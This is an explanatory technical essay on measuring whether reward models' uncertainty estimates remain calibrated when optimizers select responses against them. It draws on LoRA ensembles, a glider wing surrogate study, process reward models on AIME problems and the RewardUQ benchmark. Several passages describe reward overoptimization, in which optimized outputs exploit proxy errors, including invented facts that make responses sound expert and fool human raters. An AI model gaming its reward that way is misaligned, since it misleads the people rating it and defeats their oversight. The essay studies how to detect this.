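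The uncertainty of an ordinary LoRA ensemble rose quickly until the KL divergence reached about 50, then leveled off. After that, the uncertainty could hardly separate responses with high gold scores from those of overoptimized models, which had divergences of roughly 50 to 100. Best-of-1,000 has a divergence of only 5.9, so a test based on best-of-n would have ended long before that point.

A penalty that has leveled off no longer restrains the optimizer. Suppose the stated standard deviation is 2.0 at a divergence of 50 and 2.1 at 100, while the predicted rating rises by 1 point. An agent that maximizes the predicted rating minus twice the standard deviation still gains 0.8 points by going further, even if the true rating is falling.

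Zhai and colleagues then trained the ensemble with an extra term that makes its members' matrices more different from each other. This version's uncertainty rose more gradually. On a summarization task, a penalty based on it kept the gold score from falling in runs with four random seeds. The proxy had 350 million parameters and the gold model had 6 billion, so the result may not hold for much larger reward models.

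Zhai and colleagues also report expected calibration error (ECE), but only on ordinary test pairs, and the figures are hard to interpret. All six reward models had an accuracy of about 70% and an ECE between 0.48 and 0.52. Under the usual definition, a model with that accuracy that always stated 50% confidence would have an ECE of only about 0.2. They rescaled the scores so that the largest difference in the test set corresponded to 99% confidence, so a single extreme pair determines every stated probability.

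### Errors that proxy and gold model share

If the gold model labels the proxy's training data, its labels are correct by definition in the experiment, but a proxy may learn them more easily than human judgments if the two models had similar pretraining. Zhang and colleagues took both models from the LLaMA family, and Ahmed and colleagues took both from the OPT family. If the gold labels were easier to learn, the proxy's errors would be smaller than with human labels, and its uncertainty might look better calibrated.

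A different problem arises when the proxy is trained on human judgments and the gold model serves only as the judge. In Zhai and colleagues' second task, question answering, the proxy had 7 billion parameters and was trained on Anthropic's set of human comparisons. The gold model had only 3 billion parameters, but they chose it because it was trained on more data overall. That data included the Anthropic set, so the two models may have learned the same mistakes.

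Mistakes that the proxy shares with the gold model make the proxy look better than it is. Suppose 100 responses all have a true rating of 6. The proxy's error on each is the sum of two independent parts, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the gold model shares one of them. The response with the highest proxy score averages 7.8, which is 1.8 points too high. Selection favors both parts equally, so the gold model rates this response at 6.9 on average. The tester therefore measures an overestimate of 0.9 points, half the real one, and wrongly concludes that the search found a better response than average. Errors that only the gold model makes are less harmful, because the search does not select for them and they average out.

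The gold model is also far from its training data at these inputs. If the optimizer converges on 800-word responses and neither model was trained on any that long, the gold model's rating depends on how it extrapolates. Human ratings of a random sample of the optimized responses show how much the gold model can be trusted there.

Constant offsets between scores can also distort the comparison. *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, notes that adding a constant to every score does not change the usual training loss. Proxy and gold scores can therefore differ by a constant even if the two models agree on every pair of responses. Members of an ensemble can differ in the same way, which inflates the ensemble's spread. A tester can avoid this by comparing the models' predicted probabilities that an optimized response beats an ordinary response to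 the same prompt.

### Simulators and learned oracles

In engineering, a simulator can calculate the outcome for any design, so researchers can check exactly how well the model predicts the simulator's results. This check doesn't show whether the simulator matches the real world, and an optimizer can exploit a simulator's flaws as readily as a reward model's.

If no simulator exists, researchers sometimes fit a model to all the available measurements, give the optimizer only some of them, and treat the model's predictions as the truth. This *learned oracle* is a gold model for designs and has the same weaknesses. If it is a random forest, its predictions are flat beyond its data, like those of the tree models in the engineering tests. If the true values decline there, a proxy that wrongly predicts a plateau will look more accurate than one that correctly predicts the decline.

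Fitting several kinds of oracle to the same measurements gives a partial check. If a model is calibrated according to one oracle but overconfident according to another that fits the measurements equally well, the benchmark cannot show whether the model is calibrated for those designs. Agreement between the oracles is less conclusive, since they may all miss the same effect.

### New simulations of optimized wings

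In *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design*, Lipaei, Ghaemi and Sabzikari (2025) ran new simulations after their design search had finished. Their database held 150,000 simulated wings and flight conditions from Tornado, a program that calculates lift and drag by representing a wing as a grid of vortices. They trained five networks on part of it and used conformal prediction to build joint 95% intervals, which should contain all 14 design-relevant outputs at once 95% of the time.

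On wings like the training data, the ensemble's own 95% intervals contained all 14 values in only 17.5% of cases, and the conformal step raised that share to 94.7%. On wings chosen to be extreme, the share with the conformal step fell to 73.8%. A version that widened the intervals with distance from the training data raised it to 91.1%, but its intervals were 55% wider on average.

Of the 16,384 wing shapes in the initial search, 2,998 met every constraint at three speeds, even at the unfavorable ends of their intervals. Of these, 198 offered the best available trade-offs between drag, bending load and directional stability. Lipaei and colleagues chose 20 wings, fixed every part of the method, and then simulated each wing at each speed, which gave 60 new runs. All 14 simulated values fell inside their intervals in 58 runs (96.7%), and all 60 runs met the constraints.

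Freezing everything before the new runs makes this a fair test, but the search stayed close to the data. It rejected any wing that was further from its nearest training examples than 95% of the calibration data were from theirs. It also filtered a fixed list of shapes instead of repeatedly changing them to improve their predicted performance. The result supports the intervals after moderate selection near the training data, which is what Lipaei and colleagues designed their method for. Some of the 20 wings were chosen for the best predicted value on one objective and others for variety, so the 96.7% does not estimate interval coverage for any well-defined population of optimized wings.

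Tornado produced both the training data and the new runs, so the test could not reveal errors in Tornado itself. The program assumes that air has no viscosity and flows smoothly along the wing. Lipaei and colleagues warn that where the flow separates from the surface, errors could be larger than their tests suggest, and they present the wings only as candidates for more detailed study.

### How many new labels a test needs

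If the true interval coverage is 95%, coverage measured on 60 independent labels has a standard error of √(0.95 × 0.05 / 60), or 2.8 percentage points. With 58 successes out of 60, the 95% confidence interval extends from about 88% to nearly 100%. The three runs for one wing are probably not independent. If they always succeeded or failed together, the standard error would be 4.9 points, the same as with 20 independent labels.

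Rare failures take more labels to detect. If 1% of optimized inputs fail, the probability that n random labels include no failure is 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5% at n = 299. So a tester needs about 300 labels with no failures to rule out a failure rate of 1% with 95% confidence. The table gives both figures for several sample sizes.

| Independent labels | Standard error at 95% interval coverage | Failure rate ruled out if no label fails |
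|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.9 points | 13.9% |
| 60 | 2.8 points | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.3 points | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.7 points | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.4 points | 0.1% |

So the 60 runs that met every constraint are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 5%, or nearly 14% if each wing counts only once. Tornado had already produced 150,000 results for the database, and 3,000 more runs would have added only 2% to that total. Wind-tunnel tests and expert reviews cost far more, so the number of labels usually limits what a tester can claim from them.

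### Repeated attempts at checkable problems

A program can check the answers to some tasks, such as mathematics problems with a known solution. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, used such tasks to test *process reward models*, which score a language model's partly finished solution. Developers often read the score as the probability that the language model will reach the correct answer. To measure that probability, Park and colleagues had the language model continue from the same partial solution many times and counted how often these continuations, called *rollouts*, succeeded.

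They tested six language models on MATH500, a set of problems similar to the reward model's training data, and on harder problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). They also recalibrated the reward model by retraining its last layer on rollouts for 500 other problems from the MATH collection. The table shows the ECE before and after recalibration, and how often each language model solved an AIME problem in one attempt.

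| Language model | MATH500, before | MATH500, after | AIME, before | AIME, after | AIME success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.9% | 9.4% | 23.6% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.7% | 15.2% | 28.4% | 7.8% | 2.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 15.5% | 14.1% | 40.1% | 8.7% | 9.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 9.8% | 8.6% | 35.5% | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 13.1% | 9.1% | 47.6% | 7.6% | 7.8% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 11.0% | 8.6% | 50.8% | 6.9% | 14.1% |

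Nearly all the error before recalibration was overconfidence. For R1-Qwen-7B on AIME, overestimates accounted for 97% of the average squared error. One cause is that the reward model scores a partial solution without information about which language model will finish it. The score is therefore the same for a strong model and a weak one, even when only the strong one is likely to succeed.

A second experiment shows the effect of this overconfidence. It used the reward model's score to set the number of attempts at each problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, reaching a 99% chance of at least one success takes ln(0.01) / ln(1 − p) attempts, which the experiment capped at 64. Before recalibration, the system made an average of 1.25 attempts per AIME problem. A single attempt is enough only if p is at least 99%, so the reward model must have given at least three quarters of the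 problems at least a 99% chance of success before any attempt, while Llama-3.2-1B solved 0.4% of the problems.

The very low errors after recalibration are easy to match. Predicting zero for every AIME problem would give Llama-3.2-1B an ECE of about 0.4%, the same as the recalibrated model's.

With rollouts, one can estimate the true probability at each input and so measure regret directly, not just calibration. The squared difference between the forecast and the observed success rate s overstates regret by p(1 − p)/N on average, where p is the true probability and N is the number of rollouts. With eight rollouts and p = 0.5, this excess is 0.031. Subtracting s(1 − s)/(N − 1) removes the excess on average. But more rollouts of the same problem are no substitute for more problems. The two years of AIME contain only 60 problems, and a reward model that misjudges one problem will probably misjudge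 many of the partial solutions to it.

The main burden is computation, which grows quickly. If a tester takes eight solutions to each of 500 problems, stops each at ten points, and runs eight rollouts from every point, the language model must finish 320,000 solutions. The check can also mislead, because a solution with wrong reasoning can still reach the right final answer, and a program that doesn't work can pass a weak set of tests.

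Park and colleagues drew their partial solutions from ordinary attempts, so the table shows calibration on harder problems, not on optimized inputs. To test optimized inputs with the same method, a tester could run a search that keeps the highest-scoring partial solutions, then start rollouts from those. The scores of these partial solutions should be more inflated than average, since the search selects for overestimates.

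### When people can be fooled

For most responses to open-ended prompts, human judgment is the only available ground truth. New human labels cost more than gold scores, but they don't depend on how another network extrapolates. They can still be wrong in the same way as the proxy. If raters overlooked invented facts in the original comparisons, the reward model has learned not to penalize them, and an optimizer may produce more of them. Similar raters judging the optimized responses will then repeat the original mistake. Zhai and colleagues give examples of overoptimized text consistent with this problem, including invented information that makes a response sound expert.

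Using a language model as the judge does not remove the problem. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4's verdicts depended strongly on the order of the two responses, so they added human labels.

One remedy is to have experts with more time and better tools recheck a random sample. Suppose ordinary raters approve 900 of 1,000 optimized programs, which matches the reward model's prediction of 90%. Experts recheck 100 of the 1,000 at random and find that the raters wrongly approved 30 and judged the other 70 correctly. Subtracting this 30% from the 90% approval rate gives an estimate that 60% of the programs work. The reward model is therefore calibrated for approval but overconfident by 30 points about whether the code works.

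The ordinary labels add little in this example. The combined estimate has a standard error of 4.6 points, compared with 4.9 for the 100 expert labels alone. If only 5% of programs had fooled the raters, the combined estimate would have a standard error of 2.4 points, compared with 3.6 for the expert labels alone. Ordinary labels are therefore most useful where raters are rarely fooled. A tester can check this only by collecting some expert labels at the same optimization strength, because raters who judge ordinary responses well may do worse on responses optimized to please them.

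### A benchmark without optimized responses

*RewardUQ* compares four ways to estimate a reward model's uncertainty: ensembles of small output networks, LoRA ensembles, dropout, and a Bayesian last layer. Each method gives every response a score and an interval around it. When the model compares two responses, its prediction counts as confident if their intervals do not overlap. The paper then measures the share of all pairs on which the model is confident and right, and the share on which it is confident and wrong.

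The framework uses the ordinary ECE for the predicted probabilities and adds a *bound calibration error* for the intervals. The tester groups pairs by the upper bound on the stated probability and counts only the amount by which the observed frequency exceeds the average bound. This measure does not penalize bounds that are too wide, so an interval from 0 to 1 always scores perfectly. To select the settings for each method, the researchers excluded those with an ECE above 0.05 or a bound error above 0.01, then ranked the rest by a score that rewards confident correct predictions and penalizes confident errors.

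This ranking is not always right for a cautious agent. Suppose two reward models both choose the better response in 80% of pairs. The first is confident and right on 50% of pairs and confident and wrong on 2%. For the second, these figures are 70% and 10%. With the researchers' weights, the first scores 0.54 and the second 0.56. But an agent that acts only on confident predictions would be wrong in about 4% of the cases where it acts with the first model, and in 12.5% with the second.

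No method was best throughout. The size of the language model and its starting weights mattered more than the choice of method, and models already trained as reward models were usually the best starting point. The gains shrank as models got larger, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. Calibration also got worse on new data. The limits of 0.05 and 0.01 on the two errors applied to comparisons from the same collection as the training data. On RewardBench, a separate public test set, the errors typically stayed below 0.10 and 0.04.

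None of the test responses in *RewardUQ* were optimized against the models tested. RewardBench is a fixed set of comparisons, and the researchers left out reinforcement learning to study the uncertainty estimates on their own. The paper can help a developer choose which methods to try, but its calibration figures don't apply to responses that an optimizer has selected.

### Measuring calibration at several optimization strengths

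A direct test combines the frozen design of the glider study with several levels of optimization. For a reward model that predicts ratings, it could work as follows:

1. Freeze the reward model, its uncertainty estimate, and any penalty for uncertainty.
2. Optimize the objective that the agent will really use, including the penalty, at several strengths. These could be best-of-1, 10, 100 and 1,000, or stages of reinforcement learning. Include at least one strength beyond the planned use.
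3. Draw a random sample of 300 responses at each strength, each to a different prompt. Choosing the most striking ones would bias the result.
4. Have two people rate each response independently, without knowing its score or the optimization strength. Have experts recheck some responses at every strength.
5. At each strength, compare the average prediction with the average rating, and the stated standard deviation with the actual error.
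6. Within each strength, group the responses by stated uncertainty and plot the actual error of each group against it.

With four strengths, this takes 2,400 ratings plus the expert checks. The typical error in the fifth step is the square root of the average of (m − y₁)(m − y₂), where m is a prediction and y₁ and y₂ are two ratings. This is the same kind of product used earlier to measure regret. The table shows a hypothetical result.

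| Strength | Stated standard deviation | Typical error | Error divided by stated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Best-of-10 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Best-of-100 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Best-of-1,000 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Error grows faster than stated uncertainty as strength increases, although a plot of one against the other would look reassuring because both rise in every row. An agent that subtracts twice the stated standard deviation subtracts two typical errors at best-of-1 but only two thirds of one at best-of-1,000. If the ratio in the last column had stayed near 1.8 at every strength, multiplying the stated values by 1.8 would have corrected them. Because the ratio grows with strength, no single multiplier works at every strength, and the results don't give a reliable multiplier for strengths beyond the last one tested.

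The sixth step can reveal a failure that does not show up in these averages. At best-of-100, the typical error might be 1.4 for responses with a stated value of 0.4 and also 1.4 for those with a stated value of 1.2. If so, the penalty is steering the agent towards responses that are no safer than the others, and multiplying every stated value by the same number would not change that.

Developers will usually want to add the new ratings to the training data, which is sensible. But retraining changes which inputs the next search finds, so they then have to repeat the test with a fresh sample.
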